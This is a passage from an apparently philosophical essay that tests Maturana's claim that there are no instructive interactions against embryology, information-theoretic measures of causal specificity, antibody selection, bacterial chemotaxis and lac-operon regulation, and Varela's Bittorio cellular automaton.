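Biologists call a cause instructive if it determines what a cell becomes, and permissive if it only lets the cell do something it could already do. For example, some surfaces in a laboratory dish let nerve fibres grow without affecting their direction, whereas an instructive surface would steer them. Maturana's claim that there are no instructive interactions raises a question similar to one that embryologists have argued about since the 1920s. If every signal between cells turned out to be permissive, that would support the claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result.

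These signals come from within the embryo, but for a single cell, the neighbouring cells belong to the medium.

A cell's neighbours clearly affect how it develops. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the cells of sea urchin embryos at the two-cell and four-cell stages, as Marcel Weber recounts in *Philosophy of Developmental Biology* (2022). Each cell grew into a whole but rather small larva, although in an undisturbed embryo it would have formed only part of one. Wilhelm Roux had earlier punctured single cells of frog embryos and obtained half-embryos, which he took as proof that each cell's fate was fixed. Later researchers found that the half-embryos formed because the dead cell was still attached. But a neighbour could have this kind of effect merely by triggering a response that the cell itself determines.

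### The organiser

In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold published what is probably the most famous experiment in embryology. Mangold took a newt embryo at the stage when its outer cells begin to fold inwards, cut out a piece from the edge of the fold, and grafted it onto the belly of another embryo. The second embryo developed an extra body axis, with its own head and tail. The donor and host were species of different colours, so Mangold could tell their cells apart. Most of the extra axis, including its nervous system, came from the host. Dawid (2004) explains in *Organizing the Vertebrate Embryo* that these host cells would otherwise have become belly skin or gut. Spemann and Mangold called the grafted piece the organiser.

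The graft seemed to have instructed its surroundings, but other researchers then found that a boiled organiser also worked, as did tissue from other animals and a dye called methylene blue. Even grains of sand worked, though they could not have contained a plan for a nervous system. By the 1970s, according to a developmental biologist whom Weber quotes, people commonly said that the organiser had "set developmental biology back by 50 years".

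Work on the African clawed frog explained much of this. *Neural Conversion and Patterning of Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* describes how embryonic cells that would normally form skin turned into nerve tissue when researchers simply separated them for a while. In the intact embryo, proteins called BMPs keep these cells on the path to skin. The organiser secretes substances that block BMP signalling, according to *Distinct Steps of Neural Induction Revealed by Asterix, Obelix and TrkC*. The organiser therefore works partly by removing an inhibition, which is close to what Maturana meant by triggering.

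Biologists disagree about how far this result extends. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, the philosopher Brett Calcott (2017) quotes Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart as saying that embryonic induction turned out to be permissive and that nobody has found the instructive kind. Scott Gilbert, however, lists several cases he considers instructive.

The answer depends partly on which feature of the result is being explained. Spemann accepted that the organiser acted as a trigger and that most of the complexity lay in the responding tissue. But he pointed out that a living graft determined the new axis's direction, even when that direction ran against the host's axis. With a dead inducer, the host determined the direction.

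The choice of graft also affected which structures formed. In 1933 Otto Mangold took four regions from the roof of the embryonic gut and inserted each into a younger newt embryo. One region produced little more than sensory buds, another an almost complete head with a single eye, another ear vesicles, and the last a spinal cord and a limb. *Developmental mechanisms directing early anterior forebrain specification in vertebrates* reports that younger organisers induced a complete nervous system, whereas older ones induced an axis without eyes. An organiser can thus be permissive for whether nerve tissue forms and instructive for which part of the body forms and which way it faces.

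### Frog mouthparts on a newt

In 1932 Spemann and Oscar Schotté moved skin between frog and newt embryos. They took skin that would have covered a frog's flank and placed it where a newt's mouth was about to form. They also made the reverse exchange. The results, together with what the skin does if left in place, were:

| Where the skin develops | Skin from a frog | Skin from a newt |
|---|---|---|
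| Flank | Frog flank skin | Newt flank skin |
| Mouth region of the other species | Horny jaws and suckers, as in a tadpole | Teeth and balancers, as in a newt larva |

When Spemann and Schotté moved skin from a frog embryo's flank to the mouth region of a newt embryo, it formed a tadpole's horny jaws. No newt has such jaws, so the newt's tissues could not have contained a plan for them. The skin's own constitution determined that the mouthparts were a frog's, which is excellent evidence that outside influences work through a system's own structure. But the surroundings determined that the skin became mouthparts at all, since it would not have formed jaws if left on the flank.

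Morphogens, signals whose effects depend on their concentration, are harder to describe as switches than the newt's signal, which could still be described as switching the frog skin between two programmes it already contained. Around 1990 Jeremy Green and Jim Smith exposed cells from early clawed frog embryos to different doses of activin, a signalling protein. At very low doses the cells became skin, at higher doses muscle, and at still higher doses notochord, the rod that precedes the backbone. The cells' structure determined which fates were possible and the doses at which one gave way to the next, but the experimenters chose among them by choosing the dose.

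### Specificity in bits

Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to measure such differences in 2015. They defined the causal specificity of a cause C for an effect E as the mutual information between interventions on C and the resulting values of E:

specificity = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits. If there are n equally likely outcomes, it is log₂ n, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3. H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains after an experimenter has set the cause to a known value. The hat means that the experimenter sets the cause, as in Woodward's test, instead of observing it.

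Woodward illustrated specificity with a radio, and Calcott added the numbers. The radio has an on-off switch and a dial with eight stations, and someone sets both at random. The radio is silent half the time, and each station plays one-sixteenth of the time. The uncertainty about what the listener will hear is 2.5 bits.

- **The switch:** if the listener knows it is off, no uncertainty remains, and if it is on, 3 bits remain. The average is 1.5 bits, so the specificity of the switch is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit.
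- **The dial:** if the listener knows its position, the radio may still be on or off, which leaves 1 bit. The specificity of the dial is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits.

The dial's specificity rises to 3 bits when the radio is on and falls to zero when it is off. It also depends on the number of stations. A dial with 32 stations has a specificity of 2.5 bits when someone sets the switch at random. The switch's specificity can never exceed 1 bit because it has only two positions.

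The same calculation applies to the three machines with which one can test Maturana's arguments. Suppose that the input and the present state are each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Machine | Specificity of the input | Specificity of the input, given the present state | Specificity of the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Copying | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
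| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With the exclusive-or machine, such as a retractable pen, the input doesn't help predict the result unless one knows the present state. Once the state is known, the input determines the result completely. Rama (2026), in *Developmental Synergistic Information*, describes an imaginary cancer that follows the same rule, developing only if exactly one of two genes is active. Knowing whether one gene is active therefore doesn't help predict who will fall ill, but knowing this for both genes predicts it with certainty.

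The numbers also depend on how often each state occurs. If the exclusive-or machine is in state 0 nine times out of ten, the specificity of the input alone rises from 0 to about 0.53 bits. Similarly, most retractable pens are left closed, so even in the dark a click will usually bring out the tip.

These figures give an exact meaning to the claim that the outside specifies nothing about the result. On the strictest interpretation, every outside event has zero specificity once the system's state is known. The ignoring machine meets this condition, but its input also triggers nothing. A looser interpretation would let outside events act as switches, with a specificity of up to 1 bit. Activin exceeds even this limit. If an experimenter chose doses so that skin, muscle and notochord were equally likely, and each dose reliably produced one of them, activin's specificity would be log₂ 3, or about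 1.6 bits.

In 2013 Julien Dubuis, William Bialek and colleagues measured the levels of four proteins along the length of fruit fly embryos. Each protein's level carried nearly 2 bits of information about a cell's position, and the four together were enough to locate a cell to within about 1% of the embryo's length. These measurements show how much detail is available for a cell to respond to, though they are correlations rather than the results of an intervention.

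### Calcott and Bourrat on what makes a cause instructive

Woodward had suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott thought this was too simple and tested it on an imaginary device, an upright board studded with pins, with two slots at the top and four buckets at the bottom. A ball dropped into a slot bounces off the pins until it lands in a bucket. The slots represent the presence or absence of an inducing signal, the buckets represent cell types, and the layout of the pins represents the DNA. Calcott named the device after C. H. Waddington, who had pictured development as a marble rolling down branching valleys.

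A computer worked out where the ball would go in each of 3,306,664 layouts. Four of them show the problem:

| Layout of the pins | Ball from the left slot | Ball from the right slot | Specificity of the slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | Any bucket, more often on the left | Any bucket, more often on the right | 0.18 bits |
| One funnel | Bucket 3 | Bucket 3 | 0 bits |
| Two-way split | Bucket 1 or 2 | Bucket 3 or 4 | 1 bit |
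| Two funnels | Bucket 2 | Bucket 3 | 1 bit |

Only the layout with two funnels works like an embryo's reliable switch between two types of tissue. Yet its slot is just as specific as the slot in the two-way split, and more specific than the slot above evenly spaced pins. Low specificity therefore does not identify a permissive cause. Calcott added a requirement of precision, meaning that each setting of the cause leads to exactly one outcome. On this account, a permissive cause is a simple switch that precisely controls an effect with more possible states than the switch could control unaided. This is possible only because something else has narrowed the outcomes.

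In this example, the pins are the instructive cause. Calcott measured how much they control the relation between slots and buckets, rather than how much they control the buckets. The pin layouts produce 5,683 different relations, and the pins' specificity for these relations is about 8.2 bits. Their specificity for the buckets is only 0.26 bits, compared with 0.67 bits for the slots.

Calcott does not discuss Maturana, but this analysis is the best formal version of Maturana's picture. An outside event selects a slot, and the structure determines what each slot does. The analysis also shows that this picture does not establish Maturana's conclusion, because with two funnels, whoever chooses the slot still determines whether the ball lands in bucket 2 or bucket 3. A board could also have a hundred slots, each leading to its own bucket, and its structure would then give the person dropping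 the ball very fine control.

Pierrick Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objected that Calcott had overlooked half of what Woodward said about specificity. Besides a cause's range of influence, which mutual information measures, Woodward had described one-to-one specificity, in which each state of the cause produces one state of the effect and each state of the effect has one cause. Bourrat measured departures from this ideal by adding the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, and dividing by their joint uncertainty:

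departure = [H(E | Ĉ) + H(Ĉ | E)] ÷ H(E, Ĉ)

A score of 0 means a perfect one-to-one relation. Bourrat proposed that an instructive cause has both a wider range of influence and a lower score than a permissive one. For the radio with eight stations, the switch scores 0.6 and the dial 0.625, so the dial is more specific by range but the switch is more specific by score. With sixteen stations, the dial scores 0.6 and the switch about 0.67, so the dial meets both conditions for an instructive cause. Bourrat accepted that the distinction loses its appeal when a dial has fewer than about ten positions.

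Calcott replied in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, conceding that precision was related to one-to-one specificity and that the earlier paper had missed the connection. But the two differ, because many causes can each lead precisely to the same effect. Calcott also showed that subtracting Bourrat's score from 1 gives the mutual information divided by the joint uncertainty, so one-to-one specificity is just range of influence on a scale from 0 to 1.

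The more important disagreement was about biology. Bourrat had compared permissive causes to background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes to triggers, such as striking it. Calcott answered that an inducer is a trigger in either case, and that embryologists wanted to know whether this trigger was permissive or instructive. Calcott also argued that the radio was too simple a model, because its switch always works, whatever the dial's position, whereas in an embryo the existence of a reliable switch itself needs explaining. Bourrat rejected these criticisms in a reply, *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-one Specificity* (2019), and denied that the board was a better model than an extended version of the radio.

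Calcott's argument about embryos is the stronger one, because it is hard to see why adding a tenth station to a radio should make its dial instructive. But biologists use words like "instructive" in several ways, and no single measure is likely to fit them all. Neither position supports the claim that nothing outside a system specifies what happens in it, because both allow an outside cause to have fine control over its effect.

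### How the body makes antibodies

Maturana's own example from immunology raises a different problem, which is how the body can make antibodies even to synthetic chemicals that none of its ancestors ever met. Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign substances, called antigens. In 1930 Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed that the antigen acts as a template. The chemist Linus Pauling developed the idea in *A Theory of the Structure and Process of Formation of Antibodies* (1940), proposing that an unfinished antibody folds against the antigen and keeps the matching shape. This explained why the range of antibodies seemed unlimited (*Without Miracles*).

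In the 1950s Niels Jerne, David Talmage and Macfarlane Burnet proposed selection instead. In clonal selection, the version that prevailed, the body makes a huge variety of immune cells before it meets the antigen, and each cell makes one kind of antibody. The antigen binds to the cells whose antibodies happen to fit, and these cells multiply. The biochemist Gerald Edelman described this process in his 1972 Nobel lecture.

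Two experiments were particularly damaging to the template theory. In 1958 Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg immunised rats against two kinds of bacteria and found that single cells made antibodies to one or the other, but not both. In 1964 Edgar Haber unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold with no antigen present. The fragments regained their ability to bind the antigen, so their own amino acid sequence, not a template, determined their shape.

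In 1978, Maturana cited Edelman's work as an example of selection by triggering. The Brazilian immunology site Blog da SBI (2014) connects the failure of the template theory with Maturana's general claim that nature contains no instructive interactions. The case supports part of his view. An antibody can fit an antigen closely without having been shaped by it, contrary to what people had assumed, and looking for variety that already existed in the body was the better strategy.

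Selection can be just as specific as moulding. Suppose a body has eight kinds of immune cell, and each of eight antigens fits a different kind. If a doctor injects one of the antigens at random, its specificity for which antibody becomes common is 3 bits. The figure would be the same if the antigen had moulded the antibody, because specificity measures how closely the result follows the cause, regardless of how the match comes about.

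The mechanisms differ in other ways. A template could produce an antibody to a ninth antigen even if no existing cell fitted it, whereas selection could not. Under selection, the antigen also has no effect on the shape of the antibody that a given cell was already making. But the selected cells mutate their antibody genes as they multiply, and the cells that bind the antigen best tend to survive, so after a few weeks the body contains antibodies that did not exist before the infection. The antigen strongly affects which mutations last, although they arise whether or not they improve the fit.

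The immune system is therefore good evidence against instructive interactions in which the outside agent acts as a mould. But if an interaction is instructive whenever the outside agent specifies the resulting state, then every vaccination is instructive. A nurse who injects tetanus vaccine instead of measles vaccine determines which antibodies the patient will produce, within the range that the patient's cells can make.

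### Do genes carry instructions?

When an inducing signal turns out to be a simple switch, biologists usually look for the instructions in the genes. Gilbert, for example, argues that the specificity of a response has to come from somewhere and is often a property of the genome. The biologist Jacques Monod went further and described the building of an organism as "not a creation" but "a revelation" of a plan already present in its constituents.

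Maturana rejected this as firmly as he rejected instruction from outside. In *Biology of Language* he used a passage from Monod as his example of a vitalistic explanation, because it locates the secret of life in the amino-acid sequences of proteins and so attributes a property of the whole system to one of its components. Susan Oyama, a leading figure in developmental systems theory, also argued against treating genes as instructions that exist before development. In her view, the information that shapes an organism arises during development, from the interaction of genes, cells and surroundings. Rama tries to make this idea exact by measuring the information that is available only from several causes taken together, as in the exclusive-or machine.

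The sequence of letters in a gene determines the sequence of amino acids in a protein, so genes are clearly very specific causes of this kind of effect. With twenty possible amino acids, each position can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. But genes are not the only specific causes of a protein's sequence. Many cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene in different ways, so that one gene yields several proteins. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that specificity is distributed among several factors. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replied that their objections to giving genes a special place can be answered.

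How much the genes specify also depends on what one compares. A cause that does not vary among the cases compared has zero specificity, however important it is. A person's skin and liver cells have almost exactly the same DNA, so the difference between them must be explained by the signals they received, not by their DNA. But in Spemann and Schotté's experiment, the genes do explain why the jaws were a frog's rather than a newt's. There is therefore no general answer to whether genes or surroundings carry the instructions. Perhaps for this reason, biologists who measure information in embryos take little interest in ranking genes against other causes, according to *Positional Information and the Measurement of Specificity* (2022).

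Calcott more usefully suggests that DNA is specific both for proteins and for the conditions under which a cell makes them, just as the pins determine what each slot does. This fits Maturana's story of the builders who work from books of instructions without a plan of the house. Calcott warns that this does not show that DNA specifies the finished organism.

Genes can also come from outside. Since about 1980 drug companies have inserted the human insulin gene into bacteria, which then produce human insulin. They later made a faster-acting insulin by altering the gene to swap two neighbouring amino acids. The bacterium's own machinery makes the protein from the gene, and the same DNA in a test tube of water would produce nothing. But the bacterium would never have made insulin by itself, and the engineers chose each amino acid in the protein.

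## Whether living cells contain real regulators

A thermostat controls a heater whatever anyone calls it, but people designed the thermostat, and a cell might keep itself stable in some other way. Some of a cell's stability comes from its whole network of reactions settling down after a disturbance, with no part doing the regulating. If all of it came about this way, Maturana could fairly say that "control" was only an observer's word for the result. But Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, argue that bacteria also contain distinct regulators, and they list the conditions a part must meet to be one. This is the strongest biological case against Maturana's claim, because biologists have worked out the mechanisms molecule by molecule.

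### Stability without a regulator

Bich and colleagues use "dynamic stability" for a network's tendency to return to a steady state, or settle into a new one, through the ordinary interactions of its parts. Their main example is the chemoton, a hypothetical minimal cell that the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti devised. It has three chemical loops: one turns food into building materials, one copies a template molecule, and one makes the membrane. Each loop depends on the others' products. If food runs short, the first loop slows, the other two receive less material, and the whole cell settles at a slower pace, even though no part is dedicated to handling shortages.

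In such a network, a change has to spread through many local reactions, which takes longer in a larger network, and the network may settle into an unsuitable state. Regulators would therefore be useful to a complex cell, but only examining real cells can show whether they contain regulators.

A harder case is feedback inhibition, in which the final product of a chain of reactions binds to an early enzyme and slows it down. Many textbooks call this regulation. Bich and colleagues call it a borderline case and classify it as dynamic stability, because the enzyme is itself part of the production chain and its activity follows directly from the amount of product. Yet calling it regulation is also consistent with the chemistry, because the enzyme has one site for its reaction and another for the product. Manufacturers of the amino acid lysine use bacteria with a mutation that disables the second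 site, so the enzyme keeps working however much lysine builds up.

### What makes a part a regulator

Bich and colleagues start from a definition of control that does not mention anyone's wishes. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, so over the time the reaction takes, the influence runs one way. They call this first-order control. Regulation is second-order control, in which a dedicated subsystem changes how the first-order controls work. It has to meet five conditions:

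1. **The cell makes the subsystem.** A thermostat fails here, since no house builds its own.
2. **The subsystem is dynamically decoupled from what it regulates.** The cell's metabolism supplies its parts and energy, but its operation does not simply follow the rate at which metabolism produces them.
3. **A specific change in conditions activates it.** The trigger might be the arrival of a certain sugar, but not a rise or fall in the amount of the subsystem itself.
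4. **It shifts the cell between ways of working that are available to it.**
5. **The new way of working copes with the change,** and so helps to keep the cell going.

Regulation differs from dynamic stability in that it requires decoupling. In the chemoton, a loop can do more only if it receives more material. A signalling protein, by contrast, can switch actions by changing shape, while the number of copies in the cell stays the same. Bich and colleagues take the decoupling requirement partly from the philosopher William Bechtel, who held that one must be able to vary a regulator "without disrupting" the processes it controls.

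### How a bacterium steers

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, the cell travels in runs of about a second while its flagellar motors turn anticlockwise. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the flagella separate and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new direction. The cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, is rising, so on average it drifts towards the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

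The signal passes from the receptor to the motor as follows:

1. An attractant binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. This makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active. CheA normally adds phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a smaller protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate group binds to a protein in the motor, FliM, and makes the motor more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate.
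4. More attractant therefore means less CheY with phosphate, and fewer tumbles.

A slower process modifies the receptors. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups to them, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes the groups. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes four or five attachment sites on each receptor. When attractant arrives and stays, tumbling drops at once, but over the next few minutes the receptors gain methyl groups and tumbling returns to its earlier rate, which biologists call adaptation. Adaptation lets the cell respond to the next change, and it works over concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

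Bich and colleagues treat the receptors and signalling proteins as the regulator and the flagella as the part it regulates. The cell has to make CheY, but the motor changes direction because of the phosphate on CheY, not because there is more CheY. Their analysis leaves out methylation, which provides the best evidence of control in the system.

### Adaptation that stays exact

If adaptation depended on a delicate balance between the amounts of each protein, a small change in one of them would spoil it. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, changed the amounts to find out. They engineered bacteria in which they could set the level of CheR, added a large dose of attractant, and filmed the cells' tumbling before and after. Biocircuits gives figures read from their graphs, some of which are:

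| CheR, compared with normal | Precision of adaptation | Time to adapt | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.4 times | 1.13 | 22 minutes | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times | 0.82 | 9 minutes | 0.40 |
| 3.3 times | 0.99 | 3 minutes | 0.50 |
| 5.7 times | 0.98 | 1 minute | 0.65 |

A precision of 1 means tumbling returned exactly to its earlier rate. Over a fifteenfold range of CheR, precision stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend, while the adaptation time fell by a factor of more than twenty and the tumbling rate more than tripled.

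A model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler had published two years earlier explains this pattern. In a simplified version, CheR works at a constant rate R, because there is only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes and it is always busy. CheB removes methyl groups only from active receptors. If a is the number of active receptors, B is CheB's maximum rate, and K is the number of active receptors at which CheB works at half that rate, then:

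rate of change of methylation = R − B × a / (K + a)

Methylation stops changing when the two terms are equal, which gives:

a = K × R / (B − R)

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this result. Suppose K is 10, R is 1 and B is 3, so the steady number of active receptors, a, is 5. If attractant cuts that number to 2, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of only 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1. Methylation therefore rises, which activates more receptors until 5 are active again. But if an experimenter raises R to 1.5, the cell settles at 10 active receptors. The result also depends on CheB acting only on active receptors. If it also removed methyl groups from inactive ones, the steady value would vary with the concentration of attractant.

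In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) recognised this as integral feedback, a standard engineering method. The correction depends on the error added up over time, so it keeps growing until no error remains. Powers's loop always left a small error because its correction was proportional to the present error alone. In the bacterium, the methyl groups on the receptors hold the running total. Yi and colleagues argue that any system that adapts perfectly despite changes in its parts must have integral feedback in some form. Integral feedback alone would not show that a system has a distinct regulator, since the running total could be spread over many reactions, but in *E. coli* biologists know which molecules carry it.

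Researchers can also alter the parts of a cell thought to regulate its behaviour. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (2015) reports that altering any one of four methylation sites on a receptor made adaptation less precise, and that altering some of them also slowed it.

Bacterial adaptation is closer to exact on average than in individual cells. In *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* (2017), the precision of adaptation varied between cells with a standard deviation equal to 40% of the mean, probably because cells differ in their mixture of receptors.

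Decoupling also has limits, because a regulator's work depends on how much of it there is, even if changes in that amount do not trigger it. Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues (2005), in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network*, found that raising all the chemotaxis proteins together, up to 6.6 times their normal level, made little difference to how well the bacteria followed a gradient, partly because extra CheZ offsets the extra phosphate reaching CheY. Below the normal level, however, chemotaxis deteriorated because the cells had too little CheY to work the motor. The motor responds properly only if the level of CheY with phosphate is within about a third of its best value. A cell that always returned exactly to a level outside this range would adapt perfectly but be unable to steer. Kollmann and colleagues therefore argue that natural selection acts on the level rather than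 on the exactness of the return.

### The lac operon

Bich and colleagues' second main example is a genetic switch that François Jacob and Jacques Monod described in 1961. *E. coli* can live on the sugar lactose, but it needs three extra proteins to do so, and making them is wasteful if there is no lactose or if glucose, a better source of energy, is available. The genes for these proteins sit side by side in a stretch of DNA called the lac operon.

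Two proteins determine whether the cell reads the genes. The lac repressor binds to the DNA and blocks the genes until allolactose, a sugar the cell makes from lactose, attaches to the repressor and makes it bind the DNA less tightly. The other protein, CAP, helps the cell's gene-reading enzyme attach to the DNA, but only when CAP has bound cAMP, a small molecule that becomes plentiful when glucose is absent.

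| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Blocks | Inactive | Off |
| Present | Present | Released | Inactive | Almost off |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks | Active | Off |
| Absent | Present | Released | Active | On |

A cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and this number stays much the same whether the genes are on or off. The switch works because the repressor changes shape, so Bich and colleagues conclude that it is decoupled from metabolism and meets their other conditions too. The separation is not complete, because one of the three proteins carries lactose into the cell, so turning on the genes increases the signal that turned them on. But a heater also affects its thermostat, and the two are still separate parts.

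### How to find a regulator

The obvious test is to remove the suspected regulator. Mutant bacteria with no working repressor still grow, but they make the lactose proteins whether or not lactose is present. Adding a working copy of the repressor gene on a separate piece of DNA makes production depend on lactose again.

A bacterium can also swim without being able to steer. Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces two tracks published in *Nature* in 1972. A normal bacterium made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average of 21.2 micrometres per second. A mutant incapable of chemotaxis swam in one unbroken run at 31.3 micrometres per second.

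Removing CheR gives a less clear result, because the cells stop tumbling altogether and one cannot tell whether they have lost only adaptation or the whole response. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025) helps to separate the two. It describes bacteria that lacked CheR and at first showed no measurable response to attractant. After evolving in the laboratory, one line responded strongly, at concentrations similar to those that affect normal cells, but its signalling did not adapt within minutes, as a swimming cell needs it to. The signalling pathway can therefore respond to attractant without the part that normally resets it.

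Removal is still too crude a test by itself. Thick stone walls keep a house at a fairly even temperature, and replacing them with thin ones would make the temperature swing, but the walls are not a regulator. One can tell the difference by trying to trigger the suspected part with a false signal. A lit match does this to a thermostat, but nothing comparable works on a wall. Experimenters can do it to both bacterial systems. *E. coli* follows methyl-aspartate, an attractant often used in experiments, although it cannot feed on it. The synthetic chemical IPTG releases the lac repressor although the cell cannot digest it, so the cell makes proteins for digesting lactose when there is none.

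The third intervention is to change the setting. Alon and colleagues did this by raising the level of CheR, which gave the cells a new tumbling rate to return to, as turning a thermostat's dial gives a room a new temperature. Adding attractant changed the rate only temporarily. The cell has no separate reference signal like the one in Powers's machine, because the setting follows from the rates of the two enzymes. But the setting is a physical property of the cell that experimenters can alter. Alon and colleagues controlled CheR with IPTG, which acts through another bacterial regulator.

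### Many regulators and no centre

In *Organization needs organization*, Bich and Bechtel (2022) use regulators to connect two ways of explaining organisms. Philosophers called new mechanists take one phenomenon, such as muscle contraction, and look for the parts and activities that produce it. Autonomy theorists, whose tradition goes back partly to Maturana and Varela, ask how an organism's parts keep one another in existence. Most cells don't divide constantly, for example, but neither group had paid much attention to how a cell comes to do different things at different times.

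They distinguish production mechanisms, which build proteins or turn flagella, from control mechanisms. A control mechanism has a part that changes with some quantity, such as the amount of lactose, and this change alters an adjustable part of a production mechanism. This is an ordinary mechanical explanation, but to connect it to autonomy, they also require that the resulting change help maintain the organism. A governor keeps a steam engine at a constant speed, but it doesn't make the engine autonomous, because the engine neither builds nor repairs itself.

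The second half of this account needs different evidence from the first. Researchers can show that the lac repressor controls the genes by removing it or giving it a false signal. To show that this control helps the cell, they have to compare how cells grow with and without the repressor in conditions like those in which they normally live. In a dish with IPTG but no lactose, the repressor's response wastes the cell's resources, even though the mechanism works exactly as before. Control can therefore occur without benefit, which is a reason to define control without mentioning benefit.

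Bich and Bechtel also argue that organisms have no chief controller. *E. coli* has separate controls for its sugar-digesting proteins, its membrane proteins and its flagella. Several controls can act on one mechanism, as the repressor and CAP do, and some controls act on each other. Bich and Bechtel call this arrangement a heterarchy rather than a hierarchy.

A control can have very wide effects without controlling everything in the cell. The oxygen that cyanobacteria release during photosynthesis damages the enzymes they use to capture nitrogen. Some species avoid the problem with an internal clock that switches genes on and off, so that the two processes happen at different times of day. But other controls still act on particular proteins, and light resets the clock. Bich and Bechtel suggest that evolution added such controls one at a time and that lineages whose controls clashed badly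 died out. This is plausible, though they acknowledge that there is little evidence about when each control appeared in *E. coli*.

### Components acting on components

A defender of Maturana can accept all these experiments. CheR acts on a receptor, CheY on a motor, and the repressor on DNA. In each case one component acts on another, and Maturana wrote in 1981, in a passage that Bich and Arnellos quote, that nothing in the network happens "with reference to the unity of the network". On this view, someone who calls CheR part of a regulator is making a comparison that is not part of the chemistry, either between the cell's tumbling before and after a disturbance or between a cell that finds food and one that does not.

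The first half of this reply is correct, but Bich and his colleagues claim only that some parts regulate others. The second half is less convincing. A receptor's activity depends both on how much attractant is present now and on how many methyl groups it has gained over the past few minutes. The cell's tumbling therefore depends on a difference between the present and the recent past, whether or not anyone observes the cell or chooses to call this a "comparison".

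Part of the disagreement is about facts. According to Bich and Arnellos, autopoietic theory holds that a living system doesn't divide sharply into fixed parts with functions of their own. This describes the chemoton well, but not adaptation in *E. coli*, which depends on particular enzymes and receptor sites.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about where to draw the boundaries of a regulator, and defenders of regulation draw them differently. Bich and colleagues found no regulator in the basic chemoton, whereas Bich and Bechtel credit Gánti with including a control mechanism that times its division. They also differ over the lac genes, which Bich and colleagues count as part of the regulator and Bich and Bechtel count as part of what it controls. To that extent Maturana was right that the description depends on the person who gives it. But under either description of the lac system,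 a cell without the repressor should make the lac proteins even when there is no lactose to digest, and it does.

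## Computer simulations of structural coupling

A programmer knows every rule that a simulated system follows, whereas biologists rarely know all the rules of a living cell. A computer can therefore work out what each possible event would do to the simulated system in each possible state. Researchers can then calculate how much of a result the system's structure determines and how much the medium contributes.

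Most of the simulations here are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of simple cells that change step by step in response to their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* compares a simple one to the front row of a classroom.

### Bittorio

Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, introduced a ring of 80 cells called Bittorio. Each cell is in state 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its two neighbours. An eight-digit code records the rule. Varela chose from the 64 rules that treat the left and right neighbours alike.

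Left alone, some rings become all 0s or all 1s, some settle into fixed stripes, some repeat a cycle, and a few never settle. Varela then placed the ring in a medium of random 0s and 1s. When a 0 or 1 from the medium meets a cell, it replaces that cell's state. This change leaves no visible mark on a uniform ring or on one that never settles, so Varela concentrated on the rings with stripes or cycles.

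Under one rule, a single event changes the ring's stable pattern and a second event at the same cell changes it back. In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch called this ring an "odd sequence recognizer", because only an odd number of events leaves it changed. Another ring, with the code 01101110, changes only when two events hit the same cell in succession.

A ring of six cells is enough to show how the second kind works. If the first four digits of the code apply to cells in state 0 and the last four to cells in state 1, the rule is:

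- A 0 becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ.
- A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1.
- Otherwise the cell stays as it is.

The pattern 110110 is stable under this rule. Suppose that a 0 from the medium lands on the second cell:

| Moment | One 0 arrives | 0s arrive at two steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 110110 | 110110 |
| A 0 lands on cell 2 | 100110 | 100110 |
| One step later | 111110 | 111110, which the second 0 turns into 101110 |
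| Two steps later | 100010 | 101010 |
| Three steps later | 110110 | 101010 |

After a single 0, the second and third cells each have neighbours that differ, so both become 1. The ring then passes through one more pattern and returns to its starting pattern. A second 0 at the right moment diverts the ring to 101010, which is also stable. If the second 0 comes one step later, the cell is already 0, so nothing changes. A third consecutive 0 also has no effect, so this small ring responds to two or more consecutive 0s rather than exactly two.

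The change also affects how the ring responds later. In the original pattern, a single 0 on the first cell disappears within three steps. In the new pattern, the same event turns the ring into 011011, which is stable. The rule has not changed, so the ring's past affects its present only through the pattern it produced, as Maturana said of structural coupling.

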